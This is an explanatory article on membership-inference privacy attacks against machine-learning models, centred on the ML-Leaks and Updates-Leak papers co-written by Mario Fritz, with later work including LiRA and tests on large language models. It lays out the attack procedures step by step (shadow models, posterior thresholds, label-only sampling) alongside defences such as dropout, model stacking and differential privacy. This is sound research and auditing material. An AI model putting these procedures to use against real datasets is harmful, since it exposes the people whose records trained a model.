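# Mario Fritz and colleagues on membership inference: ML-Leaks and Updates-Leak

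## What membership inference is and where the two papers began

Membership inference is a privacy attack that tries to determine whether a machine-learning model's training set contained a particular record, such as a photograph or a hospital file. The attacker usually cannot look inside the model and has to work from its outputs. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, built the first such attack on machine-learning models. Two later papers, both co-written by the computer scientist Mario Fritz, started from that work. Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *ML-Leaks*, reduced what the attacker has to know beforehand. Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2020), in *Updates-Leak*, studied models whose owners keep training them on new data, and used the change in a model's outputs to infer what the new data were.

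Both papers came mostly from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken, Germany. Ahmed Salem is first author of both. Two of his co-authors, Michael Backes and Yang Zhang, later examined his doctoral thesis at Saarland University, *Adversarial Inference and Manipulation of Machine Learning Models* (2022). *ML-Leaks* has six authors: Salem, Zhang (the corresponding author), Pascal Berrang, Fritz and Backes at CISPA, and Mathias Humbert at the Swiss Data Science Center. It appeared in February 2019 at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in San Diego, where Zhang won a distinguished paper award for a different paper, *MBeacon*, on DNA data (Ruffing, 2019, *Distinguished Paper Award at NDSS*). *Updates-Leak* followed at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2020. Its authors are Salem, Backes, Fritz and Zhang, with Apratim Bhattacharya of the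 Max Planck Institute for Informatics.

Fritz joined the CISPA faculty in 2018 after leading a research group at the Max Planck Institute. He is also an honorary professor at Saarland University. CISPA describes his field as trustworthy artificial intelligence, especially the overlap between information security and machine learning.

### One bit about one record

Salem and colleagues define a membership inference attack as a function:

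A : (x, M, K) → {0, 1}

Here x is the record, M is the target model (the model under attack), and K is whatever else the attacker knows. The value 1 means that x was in M's training set, and 0 means that it was not. Most of the argument in *ML-Leaks* concerns how little of K an attacker needs.

The attacker has only black-box access to M, so they can send it inputs and read its outputs but cannot see its parameters. Companies created this situation when they began to sell machine learning as a service. A customer uploads data to Google or Amazon, the service trains a model, and the customer queries it over the internet without learning what sort of model it is. Some services also let the customer open the model to outsiders.

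Since the attacker already has the whole record, a successful attack reveals only whether that record was in the training set. This can still do harm when the people in the training set share a sensitive trait. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training set learns that the person has the disease. In the slides for the NDSS talk, Salem and colleagues use Alzheimer's disease as the example. The example is hypothetical, and *ML-Leaks* has no experiment on medical data. Salem and colleagues left out the one hospital dataset that Shokri and colleagues had used, because *ML-Leaks* would have needed details about its preparation that Salem and colleagues lacked.

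Membership inference measures the extra risk that a person takes on by letting someone train a model on their data. It does not cover the broader harm from what a model reveals about people in general. If a model picks up a real correlation between a visible trait and a genetic risk, anyone can then guess at the genes of people who have the trait, including people who never shared their data. Shokri and colleagues point out that the maker of a useful model cannot prevent this, because the correlation holds for the whole population. The question of membership arose in genetics before it was applied to machine learning. In 2008, Homer and others showed how to detect one person's genome in a pool from published statistics about the pool.

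Fritz has also addressed this problem in health research as coordinator of PriSyn, a project to produce artificial patient data that researchers could share in place of real data. Theobald (2023), in *PriSyn project makes medical data securely usable*, quotes him on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single record can change the result of training. The method adds noise, and Fritz stressed that the data must still keep their "scientific and medical utility". He also said the project could guarantee that patients would face no privacy risk, even if researchers shared the artificial data repeatedly. Differential privacy doesn't support that guarantee, because it limits the risk without removing it. The project's closing report, CISPA's *PriSyn Abschlussbericht* (2026), describes differentially private generative models as still open to advanced attacks. The CISPA team's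 work included adapting membership inference to models of biomedical data.

### Why a model's answers give its training data away

The models in *ML-Leaks* are classifiers, which sort an input into one of several classes. For each input, a classifier returns its posteriors, one probability per class, which sum to 1. For example, a hypothetical classifier for photographs of cats, dogs and pandas might return 0.96 for cat, 0.03 for dog and 0.01 for panda on a cat photograph from its training set, but 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 on a cat photograph that is new to it. Both answers are right, and a user who sees only the word "cat" cannot tell them apart. An attacker who sees the posteriors can use the difference as a clue to whether a photograph was in the training set. It is only a clue because a very typical new photograph of a cat may also get 0.96.

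The clue is strongest when the model is overfitted, meaning it fits its training data much better than new data. Salem and colleagues measure the overfitting level as accuracy on the training data minus accuracy on new data. If the cat classifier gets 990 of its 1,000 training photographs right but only 700 of 1,000 new ones, its overfitting level is 0.99 − 0.70 = 0.29. Among their own target models, the level was 0.02 for one that predicts income from census records (the Adult dataset) and 0.78 for one that sorts small photographs into 100 classes (CIFAR-100).

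### Scoring an attack

These papers repeatedly use two measures, precision and recall. Precision is the share of the records the attacker labels as members that are in fact members. Recall is the share of all members that the attacker finds. If a test holds 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and the attacker labels 900 records as members, 810 of them correctly, then precision is 810/900 = 0.90 and recall is 810/1,000 = 0.81. An attacker who labels every record as a member would get a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.5 here, so recall means little by itself.

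Precision also depends on the share of members among the records tested. Both Shokri and colleagues and Salem and colleagues test on equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing gives a precision of 0.5. The attacker in the example wrongly labels 90 of every 1,000 non-members as members. With 10,000 records that include only 100 members, the same attacker would correctly identify 81 members and wrongly label 891 non-members. Precision would drop from 0.90 to about 0.08, although the attacker's error rates are unchanged.

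Some attacks produce a score, such as the highest posterior, and the attacker must choose the threshold above which a record counts as a member. *ML-Leaks* reports the AUC, the area under the ROC curve, for these attacks. The curve plots the share of members correctly identified against the share of non-members mistaken for members, at every possible threshold. (*ML-Leaks* calls the second quantity the "false negative rate", which must be a slip.) The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so it is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one.

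### The attack with many shadow models

An attacker who had labelled examples of members' and non-members' posteriors could train a classifier to tell them apart. The attacker can't get these labels from the target model because its training set is secret. Shokri and colleagues got around this with shadow models, which the attacker trains as stand-ins for the target and whose training records the attacker therefore knows.

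1. The attacker gathers data that resemble the target's training data. In the experiments these never overlap with the target's own records, which is the hardest case for the attacker.
2. From these data the attacker trains a number of shadow models, each on its own sample, and holds back an equally large set of records from each. The number ran from 10 for hospital records to 100 for the CIFAR photographs.
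3. The attacker queries every shadow model with its own training records and marks the posteriors "in", then queries it with the held-back records and marks those posteriors "out".
4. The attacker sorts the results by the true class of the record and trains one attack model per class. A target with 100 classes therefore needs 100 attack models. The split helps because posteriors for cats follow a different pattern from posteriors for pandas.
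5. Finally the attacker sends the record in question to the target and passes the posteriors to the attack model for that record's class, which returns "in" or "out".

The method rests on the idea that similar models, trained in the same way on similar data, will treat their training records in a similar way. The results bear this out, at least for some targets. One set of experiments used shopping histories, each a list of 600 yes-or-no entries for products bought, which the target had to sort into 100 styles of shopper. Against a model from Google's service the median precision across classes was 0.94. Against one from Amazon's, in its default settings, it was 0.74. Recall was close to 1 for both. Other Google-trained models leaked far less:

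| Training data | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Gap | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records (Adult) | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.006 | 0.503 |
| Purchases, 2 classes | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.015 | 0.505 |
| Texas hospital stays | 0.668 | 0.517 | 0.151 | 0.657 |
| Purchases, 20 classes | 1.000 | 0.781 | 0.219 | 0.590 |
| Locations visited | 1.000 | 0.673 | 0.327 | 0.678 |
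| Purchases, 100 classes | 0.999 | 0.659 | 0.340 | 0.935 |

Where the gap is close to zero, the attack does no better than random guessing. Above that, the gap only roughly predicts how well the attack works. The location model and the 100-class purchase model are about equally overfitted, yet the attack's precision is 0.68 on the first and 0.94 on the second. The number of classes (30 against 100) is probably part of the reason, since a longer list of posteriors gives the attacker more information. The type of model also matters. On the same 100-class purchase data, Amazon's models leaked less than Google's, even though their gaps were 47 and 50 points and Google's was 34. Shokri and colleagues concluded that overfitting is an important cause of the leak but not the only one.

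### What the attacker had to know

The first two steps rest on strong assumptions. To build shadow models that behave like the target, the attacker must know the target's structure and training algorithm, or have access to the commercial service that produced it. The attacker also needs data from the same distribution as the target's training set, meaning data that could have come from the same population. A rival hospital might have such data, but a stranger probably wouldn't.

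Shokri and colleagues recognized the second difficulty and offered ways around it. One is to build records from general statistics, such as how often shoppers buy each product. Another is to generate artificial records using the target model itself, which requires no outside data. The attacker picks a class, creates a random record and queries the target for the probability of that class. The attacker then randomly changes some of the record's entries and queries the target again, keeping the new version if the probability has not fallen. In the purchase experiment, the researchers began by changing 128 of the 600 entries at a time, and halved that number after every ten consecutive rejected changes, down to a minimum of four. Once the chosen class was the most likely and its probability had passed 0.2, the record became a candidate for the shadow models' training data.

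Each finished record took 156 queries on average. The experiment used 30,000 records, so it needed about 4.7 million queries to a service that charges by the query and whose operator might well notice. The attack also worked less well with these records than with real data. Overall precision fell only from 0.94 to 0.90, but recall fell from 0.99 to 0.53, so the attacker missed nearly half the members. The paper's introduction reports 90% accuracy, but that is the precision figure. On equal numbers of members and non-members, accuracy would be about 73%. For a few classes with very little training data, precision was below 0.1 because the search could not find convincing examples.

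It is less clear how well the trick works beyond yes-or-no data. The published procedure allows for other kinds of entry by drawing a new value instead of flipping a yes to a no. But Shokri and colleagues tested it only on the purchase records, and warned that it may fail on high-resolution images, where the space of possible inputs is too large to search. Salem and colleagues treat it as usable only on binary features, because of efficiency. On that reading, an attacker without suitable data could not attack a model trained on photographs or text, and most owners of such models would have had little to fear. *ML-Leaks* tested whether those owners were in fact safe, using three attackers who each know less than the one before. The third trains no shadow model at all.

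## The three attacks in ML-Leaks

### One shadow model instead of many

The first attacker in *ML-Leaks* has data from the same distribution as the target model's training set, as Shokri and colleagues also assumed. At first, this attacker also knows the target's structure and settings. The attack uses fewer models than Shokri and colleagues used, with only one shadow model and one attack model instead of one per class.

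1. The attacker splits the data in half and trains the shadow model on one half.
2. The attacker queries the shadow model with every record and keeps only the three largest posteriors, sorted from high to low (two if there are only two classes). Records from the training half get the label 1, the others 0.
3. From these labelled triples the attacker trains the attack model, a small neural network.
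4. The attacker queries the target with the record in question and passes its three largest posteriors to the attack model.

Sorting removes the information about which class got which probability. The triple 0.96, 0.03, 0.01 looks the same for a cat as for a panda, so a single attack model can handle every class.

This attack had a precision and recall of 0.95 on CIFAR-100. Salem and colleagues ran the older attack on the same data, with ten shadow models and 100 attack models, and got a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.94. Raising the number of shadow models in their own attack from one to ten made no significant difference on the four datasets they tried. Using more than three posteriors rarely helped either.

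They then trained both the target and the shadow model on Google's prediction service, which selects the type of classifier automatically. The attack's precision and recall were 0.90 and 0.89 for purchases in 100 classes, and 0.89 and 0.86 for locations, slightly better than against the models they had trained themselves. Shokri and colleagues reported a much lower precision of 0.68 for a Google-trained location model. It is not clear why the results differ, but the simpler attack is probably not the reason, since the two attacks performed about equally well when Salem and colleagues ran both on their own models.

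An attacker who can use the same service gets a similar shadow model without knowing its design. Other attackers have to guess the target's design. Guessing the wrong settings matters little. On the 100-class purchase data, a shadow model with half the target's batch size, hidden units and regularization still gave a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.83, and one with double the target's values gave 0.82 and 0.80. Choosing the wrong type of classifier is a bigger problem. The results were poor when, for example, the researchers used a random forest (a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees) as the shadow model for a neural network.

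Their solution, the combining attack, is to train one shadow model of each likely type on the same data and pool all the labelled triples. Each record then appears several times in the attack model's training data, once for each type. Salem and colleagues used three types and attacked a target of each, again on the 100-class purchases:

| Attack (precision / recall) | Neural network target | Logistic regression target | Random forest target |
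|---|---|---|---|
| Target's type known | 0.86 / 0.86 | 0.90 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Combining attack | 0.88 / 0.85 | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.94 / 0.93 |

Not knowing the target's type weakened the attack only when the target was a random forest. But the target's type was always one of the three that the attacker had trained, so the experiment doesn't show how well the attack works against other types.

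### A shadow model trained on unrelated data

The second attacker has no data resembling the target's. In this situation, Shokri and colleagues generated artificial records, using 156 queries for each. In the data transferring attack, the attacker makes none of these queries and trains the shadow model on another dataset, possibly of a completely different kind. The remaining steps are the same.

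Salem and colleagues trained a shadow model on News, a collection of newsgroup posts in 20 classes, and used it to attack a classifier of CIFAR-100 photographs. Precision was 0.94 and recall 0.93, almost as good as with a shadow model trained on CIFAR-100. A shadow model trained on photographs of faces did just as well as the CIFAR-100 one. Against a News classifier, unrelated data worked better than matching data. A shadow model trained on purchases in ten classes gave a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.92, compared with 0.88 and 0.86 for one trained on News. The losses were larger on Google's service, where a shadow model trained on location data attacked the 100-class purchase model with a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.78, about ten points below the attack with matching data.

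Newsgroup posts can help in attacking a model trained on photographs because the attack model's only input is three sorted numbers from a model's output. If two models are both heavily overfitted, each will return something like 0.99, 0.01, 0.00 for its training records and a flatter triple for new ones, whatever the records are about. The boundary that separates members from non-members for one model then works for the other. To check this, the researchers plotted the triples with t-SNE, which maps similar points close together. Members from CIFAR-100 and News fell into one region of the map, and non-members into another. MNIST (handwritten digits) and the ten-class purchases formed no clear clusters, and the attack did not transfer between them.

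So the attacker has to pick shadow data that suit the target, and Salem and colleagues offer no way to identify such data in advance. Testing a candidate dataset would require knowing some of the target's members. When Salem and colleagues compare their three attackers, they use the best transfer result for each target, which makes the second attacker look somewhat stronger than a real one would be.

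### No shadow model at all

The third attacker trains no models. They send the record to the target model and call the record a member if the highest posterior is above a threshold. Yeom and others had published a similar attack in 2018, but theirs needs the record's true class, which an attacker may not know.

Before choosing any threshold, Salem and colleagues measured how well the highest posterior separates members from non-members, and found an AUC above 0.8 on several datasets. The standard deviation of the posteriors and their entropy (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the classes) did about equally well. An actual attack still needs a threshold, though, and no fixed number such as 0.5 worked on every dataset. The researchers therefore set it with inputs that are almost certain not to be in the training set:

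1. The attacker generates 1,000 random images by choosing each pixel's value at random. For yes-or-no data, a coin flip decides each entry.
2. The attacker queries the target with all 1,000 and notes the highest posterior for each.
3. The attacker ranks these 1,000 numbers and uses the 100th highest, which marks off the top 10%, as the threshold.

Suppose the 100th highest number is 0.80. The attacker then classifies a photograph that gets 0.96 as a member and one that gets 0.60 as a non-member. A tenth of the random images would also count as members, so if real non-members get posteriors like those of random images, the attacker will misclassify about 10% of them as members.

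The two groups did get similar posteriors on CIFAR-100, and the top 10% was a good choice there and on most of the other datasets. The attack did badly on the ten-class purchases dataset. The researchers could not apply the method to Adult or News because the entries have no clear range from which to draw random values. Where it applied, the attack was only slightly worse than the two attacks that use a shadow model, mainly in precision.

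Random images may be poor substitutes for real non-members, because neural networks often return very high posteriors for inputs unlike anything in their training data. Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2021), in *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks*, therefore retested the *ML-Leaks* attacks with thresholds set by a shadow model instead of random images. One of their target models used the network design from *ML-Leaks* and was trained on 12,500 photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. Against this model, the attack on the highest posterior had a precision of 0.65 and misclassified 46% of non-members as members. The attack on the three largest posteriors identified every member but misclassified 60% of non-members, so its precision was 0.62. Both precisions are much lower than those of Salem and colleagues, whose attack did only about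 10% worse on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100.

Hintersdorf and colleagues also tried photographs from a different collection with similar content, and the attacks classified more than a third of them as members. Such overconfidence could mislead an attacker who sets the threshold with random images. If the target returns higher posteriors for noise than for real photographs, the threshold will be too high and the attacker will miss members. Lower posteriors for noise will lead the attacker to mistake too many non-members for members.

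### How much of the result is overfitting

In *ML-Leaks*, attack performance closely follows the level of overfitting at the extremes. On the Adult census data, where the accuracy gap was only 2 points, the first attacker's precision and recall were both around 0.5, no better than random guessing. On CIFAR-100, where the gap was 78 points, both were 0.95. In a more controlled test, Salem and colleagues trained the location and 100-class purchase models for 10 to 100 passes over the data and found that the attack worked better the longer the models were trained.

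The CIFAR-100 target classified practically all of its training photographs correctly but only 22% of new ones. An attacker who knows the true classes could therefore ignore the posteriors and call a photograph a member whenever the target classifies it correctly. This rule would find practically all the members and mislabel 22% of the non-members, so with equal numbers of each, its precision would be about 1/1.22, or 0.82. Using the posteriors raises the precision to 0.95 and removes the need to know the true class. That is a real gain, but much of the headline figure comes from attacking a model that hardly anyone would use.

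### What an average score hides

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) makes a more general criticism of the scores. It argues that an attack is dangerous if it can identify even a few members with confidence, and that averages over all records do not measure this. It compares two imaginary attacks that are both right 50.05% of the time. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, so it is a threat to the people it identifies. The other has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given person, which is too close to chance to threaten anyone.

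The problem also arises with real attacks. Carlini and colleagues tested the attack by Yeom and others, which classifies a record as a member if the model's loss on it is low, meaning the posterior for the true class is high. Against a CIFAR-10 model with 92% accuracy on new photographs, the attack was right 60% of the time. But of the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, which the attack ranks as most likely to be members, 48% were members. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members. The attack could therefore reliably identify non-members, which is of little use to someone looking for members.

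The best figures in *ML-Leaks*, a precision and recall of 0.95, are for equal numbers of members and non-members. They imply a false-positive rate of 5%, because an attacker who finds 950 of 1,000 members at that precision also wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 non-members. If only 1 candidate in 100 is a member, the same attacker flags 95 members and 495 non-members among 10,000 candidates, so only 16% of those flagged are members.

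Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. This is the share of members that an attack identifies when it may mislabel only, say, 1 in 1,000 non-members as members. The measure doesn't depend on how common members are, and guesses that are right only slightly more often than chance don't raise it.

### LiRA and the case for many shadow models

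To do well on this measure, an attacker has to account for some records being easier than others. A typical photograph of a cat gets a high posterior whether or not the model trained on it, while an unusual one may get a high posterior only if the model did. A single threshold for all records ignores this difference. The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced in the same paper, adjusts its test for each record.

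1. The attacker trains many shadow models on random halves of a pool of data, so that about half of the models have trained on any given record.
2. For the record in question, the attacker notes p, each shadow model's posterior for the true class, and converts it to φ = log(p / (1 − p)). On this scale the values roughly follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve.
3. The attacker fits one normal curve to the values from models that trained on the record, and another to the values from models that did not.
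4. The attacker computes φ for the target and compares the heights of the two curves at that point:

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out)

Here N is the height of a normal curve with the given mean μ and variance σ². A large Λ is evidence that the record is a member, and a Λ near 1 is no evidence either way.

In a hypothetical example with two photographs, all the variances are 1. For a typical cat, the "in" curve is centred on a posterior of 0.97 and the "out" curve on 0.96. If the target returns 0.96, Λ is about 0.96, and the attacker has learned almost nothing. For an odd-looking cat, the centres are 0.95 and 0.40. If the target returns 0.93, Λ is about 80, which is strong evidence of membership. The threshold attack in *ML-Leaks* would instead rank the typical cat as the more likely member, because 0.96 is higher than 0.93.

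Carlini and colleagues compared LiRA with earlier attacks on a CIFAR-100 model that was 60% accurate on new photographs. They gave the attacks that use shadow models 256 of them. The table shows the share of correct verdicts on equal numbers of members and non-members, and the true-positive rate when only 0.1% of non-members may be wrongly accused:

| Attack | Correct verdicts | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
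|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold (Yeom and others) | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| LiRA | 82.6% | 27.6% |

LiRA is only a few points ahead of the Shokri attack on the average score, but it finds 17 times as many members when false positives must be rare. With 100 members among 10,000 candidates, LiRA would correctly flag about 28 members and the Shokri attack about 2. Each attack would also wrongly flag about 10 non-members.

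Carlini and colleagues cite *ML-Leaks* but did not rerun its attacks, which probably would have done badly. The attack with one shadow model is a reduced version of the Shokri attack, and the attack with none closely resembles the loss threshold. Neither can distinguish an easy record from a hard one. A single shadow model was either trained on a given record or not, so it gives only one value for that record, whereas LiRA needs two distributions.

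The finding that one shadow model is enough therefore holds for average scores, but confident claims about individuals required many more. On CIFAR-10, LiRA's results improved with each added shadow model up to about 64, after which the gains were small. When all records shared one estimate of the variance, 16 models came close to the best result.

Some of the other relaxed assumptions in *ML-Leaks* hold up better under the stricter measure. Using shadow models with a somewhat different structure from the target's weakened LiRA only slightly, lowering its true-positive rate from 5% to 4% in one test. Shadow data from a different source also lowered the true-positive rate, even though the AUC went up. The link to overfitting is weaker too. Carlini and colleagues found one model that was 100 times as vulnerable as another with the same accuracy gap, and among the models they tested, the more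 accurate ones tended to leak more.

By then, auditing tools included attacks that need little compute. Song and Marn (2020), in *Introducing a New Privacy Testing Library in TensorFlow*, announced membership inference tests from Google that developers can run on their own classifiers without retraining anything. Boenisch (2021), in *Attacks against Machine Learning Privacy (Part 2)*, traces this design to the finding in *ML-Leaks* that an attacker does not need shadow models. A reassuring score from such a test means that an attack using little compute failed, and a stronger one might still succeed.

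### Large language models

Membership inference does much worse against large language models, which often see each training text only once. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, tested six attacks that need little computation on the Pythia models. They took members and non-members from the same shuffled stream of text, and no attack had an AUC significantly above 0.5. Some earlier tests had used older texts as members and newer ones as non-members, so a classifier could tell them apart by their wording without querying the model. LiRA does better but needs far more computation. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, trained over 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters, and the AUC stayed below 0.7 under ordinary training conditions. They also retrained one target 127 times on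 the same data in a different order. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 15% of the correct accusations concerned texts whose verdicts were as inconsistent across runs as coin flips. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, gave the attacker an even better reference. They inserted documents into the last stage of training of OLMo 2 1B, a billion-parameter model, and compared the result with a run whose data was otherwise identical. The AUC was 0.767, but the attack found only 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. If 1 candidate in 500 were a member, more than 99% of the accusations would be false. Whole collections are easier to detect. A test using 13 documents, each paired with a similar one that the model had not seen, had an 80% chance of showing that the model had trained on the collection. Repetition also helps the attacker.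 In a small test with scientific papers that the model had seen eight times, the attack found 79% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%.

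## The defences in ML-Leaks and how they have held up

Salem and colleagues attribute the success of their attacks mainly to overfitting, so both of their defences try to reduce it by changing how the owner trains the model. If a model treats new records much like its training records, an attacker has little evidence of which records were used in training. Reducing overfitting can also improve the model's answers on new data, which the owner wants anyway.

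Salem and colleagues assumed that the first attacker knows which defence the owner uses and trains the shadow model with it too. This matters because a defence that works only while secret is weak. They also tested the defences against the third attacker, who has no shadow model to adapt. They left out the second attacker, whose method differs from the first's only in the data it uses.

### Dropout

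Dropout is a standard technique for training neural networks. In each round of training, it randomly removes a fixed share of the network's connections and adjusts only the rest. The network therefore can't rely on any one set of connections to recognize a particular record, so it memorizes less. Salem and colleagues removed half of the connections in both the input layer and the hidden layer.

On CIFAR-100, dropout cut the first attacker's precision from 0.95 to 0.61 and recall from 0.95 to 0.60, while the model's accuracy on new photographs fell only from 0.22 to 0.21. With that precision and recall, an attacker testing 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members would wrongly flag about 384 non-members instead of 50. On the purchase data with 100 classes, precision fell from 0.89 to 0.64 and recall from 0.86 to 0.63. Dropout also made the model more accurate on over half of the datasets. On the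 purchase data with 50 classes, for example, accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.83.

Removing three quarters of the connections in both layers reduced the attack's score on the 100-class purchase data to 0.53, close to guessing, but also lowered the model's accuracy. Salem and colleagues settled on removing half as a reasonable compromise.

Dropout didn't work on every dataset. It made almost no difference to the attack on News, a dataset of newsgroup posts. The attack weakened most on the datasets where dropout had most narrowed the accuracy gap, so dropout may have left the News model as overfitted as before. On CIFAR-100, the third attacker's precision fell by more than 25% and its recall by more than 40%, but on MNIST its recall rose.

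### Model stacking

Dropout only works for neural networks. For other classifiers, Salem and colleagues propose model stacking, which builds the target out of three models:

1. The owner divides the training data into three parts that share no records.
2. The owner trains a neural network on the first part and a random forest on the second.
3. The owner runs the third part through both models and trains a logistic regression model on the posteriors they return.
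4. When a user sends a query, the first two models each process it, and the third turns their posteriors into the final answer.

Each record helps train only one of the three models, so the other two dilute what that model has memorized. On CIFAR-10, stacking reduced the first attacker's precision and recall by more than 30%. It also worked on News, where dropout had failed, with a reduction of 28%. Against the third attacker, it lowered precision on the location data by more than 20% and recall by more than 30%, though MNIST was again an exception.

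Stacking reduced accuracy more than dropout did on several datasets, including the purchase data, probably because each model learns from only a third of the training data. The Face dataset was too small to divide. Salem and colleagues therefore recommend dropout for neural networks and stacking for everything else.

### Hiding the posteriors

An owner could also return only the label, such as "cat", instead of the posteriors. *ML-Leaks* doesn't count this as a defence, because other researchers had shown that an attacker can copy a model by querying it and training a new model on the answers, even if the answers are only labels. The attacker could then read posteriors from the copy.

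This argument has a gap, because the copy never trained on the original's data and Salem and colleagues did not test whether its posteriors still reveal the original's members. *ML-DOCTOR* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2021), a comparison of four kinds of attack that Fritz, Salem, Backes and Zhang co-wrote, also provides some evidence against it. The better membership inference worked on a model, the worse copying worked (a correlation of −0.82). Overfitted models leak the most about their members, but they are also the hardest to copy because they depend heavily on their own training data, which the copier doesn't have.

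Rahimian, Orekondy and Fritz (2020), in *Sampling Attacks*, found a more direct way around hidden posteriors. Their attack estimates the posteriors from labels alone:

1. The attacker makes 100 slightly altered copies of the record, by adding random noise to each pixel of an image or by flipping a few entries of yes-or-no data.
2. The attacker sends all the copies to the target and counts the labels. If 93 come back as "cat" and 7 as "dog", the estimated posteriors are 0.93 and 0.07.
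3. The attacker applies an ordinary membership attack to these estimates, such as the threshold on the highest posterior.

The attacker tries about 20 noise levels on a shadow model and uses the one that works best, because with too little noise every copy gets the same label, and with too much the labels carry no information about the original record.

In the best case, the attack did as well as one that uses the real posteriors. It needs 100 queries per record instead of one, and its shadow model needs data resembling the target's. Hiding the posteriors doesn't prevent the attack, but makes it harder to carry out and easier to notice.

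### Dropout against a stronger attack

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and colleagues (2026) tested dropout and similar measures against LiRA, which uses many shadow models to assess each record. On the 100-class purchase data, they compared a plain network with one that had 50% dropout and twice the weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small. LiRA's true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% fell from 4.49% to 0.83%, while the network's accuracy on new records fell from 94.9% to 93.2%.

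That test changed two things at once. Jebreel and colleagues tested dropout by itself only on CIFAR-10:

| Dropout | Accuracy on new photographs | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 5.93% |
| 10% | 92.8% | 3.21% |
| 25% | 92.2% | 2.24% |
| 35% | 91.5% | 1.67% |
| 50% | 90.0% | 1.01% |

Here the dropout ratio that *ML-Leaks* recommends lowered accuracy by almost four points. A combination of milder measures protected nearly as well with a much smaller loss of accuracy. With 10% dropout, twice the weight decay, and training photographs that were rotated, recoloured and partly pasted over one another, the true-positive rate was 1.21% and accuracy was 93.2%. In *ML-Leaks*, dropout seemed not to reduce accuracy, partly because the undefended models were so overfitted that almost any regularisation would have helped them.

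Jebreel and colleagues also suggest gauging overfitting by dividing the model's average loss on new data by its average loss on training data. This works better than the accuracy gap because a model can classify training and new photographs almost equally well and still be far more confident about the training ones. In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, the undefended model had an accuracy gap of only 6 points, but its loss was 71 times as high on new photographs as on training photographs. Measures against overfitting brought the ratio below 2, and across 41 configurations, models with higher ratios leaked more. An owner can compute the ratio without running an attack.

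A realistic attacker also has to set the threshold using shadow models, and members may be rare among the candidates. Jebreel and colleagues simulated this with a threshold meant to wrongly flag only 1 in 100,000 non-members. When 1 candidate in 100 was a member, LiRA's average precision on the 100-class purchase data was 90% against the plain network and 58% against the regularized one, with large differences between targets. Against the regularized network, the attack found only about 19 of nearly 99,000 members.

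The photographs that LiRA flagged also changed from run to run. Jebreel and colleagues ran the whole CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times, training 256 regularized models each time and changing only the random seeds. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA flagged 18,132 photographs in at least one run, but only 2,748 of them (15%) in all 12. At a rate of 0.001%, the overlap was 8%. The ranking of photographs from most to least exposed was much more stable. As Jebreel and colleagues point out, this variation doesn't make any particular model safe. People whose data went into a hospital's model are at risk from that model, even if another training run would have exposed someone else.

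### Differential privacy

Dropout and stacking come with no guarantee. They stopped certain attacks on certain datasets, and a better attack might succeed. Differential privacy limits every possible attack. A randomized training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

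Suppose d contains Alice's record, d′ doesn't, and S is the set of trained models for which an attacker would call her a member. The left side is then the attacker's true-positive rate for Alice, and the probability on the right is the false-positive rate. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can have a true-positive rate of at most 0.27%. With ε = 8 and the same false-positive rate, the formula gives a limit of 298%, so it doesn't restrict the true-positive rate at all.

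The usual way to train a model with differential privacy is DP-SGD. At each training step, it calculates how each record would change the model's parameters, shrinks any change above a fixed size, adds up the changes and adds random noise to the total. More noise gives a smaller ε but usually a less accurate model.

Rahimian and colleagues tested DP-SGD against the first and third attacks from *ML-Leaks*, adding as much noise as they could while keeping about 80% of the model's original accuracy. The resulting ε was around 100 for the location data and around a billion for CIFAR-10, which gives no meaningful formal guarantee. The noise still protected well against both attacks, probably because they use only a little of the information that a model leaks. On MNIST and two other image datasets, both attacks did about as badly as guessing even on undefended models. Rahimian and colleagues attribute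 this to better network design and early stopping, which supports the emphasis on overfitting in *ML-Leaks*.

Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after testing 20 image classifiers. They reused the attack with one shadow model and gave the attack model an extra input, which was whether the target had classified the record correctly. DP-SGD generally reduced membership inference without much loss of accuracy. Knowledge distillation, which trains a second model to imitate the first one's outputs, usually helped less. Neither defence worked against the study's other attacks, such as reconstructing training images or copying the model. Without defences, all 20 models correctly classified all their training images but only 52% to 92% of new ones, so these defences also had a lot of overfitting to remove.

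### The most exposed records

Even the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is an average over all members. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) object that each person cares whether the model exposes their own record. They imagine a "defence" that reveals whether one particular person is in the training set and nothing about anyone else, which would pass the usual tests if the dataset had enough people in it.

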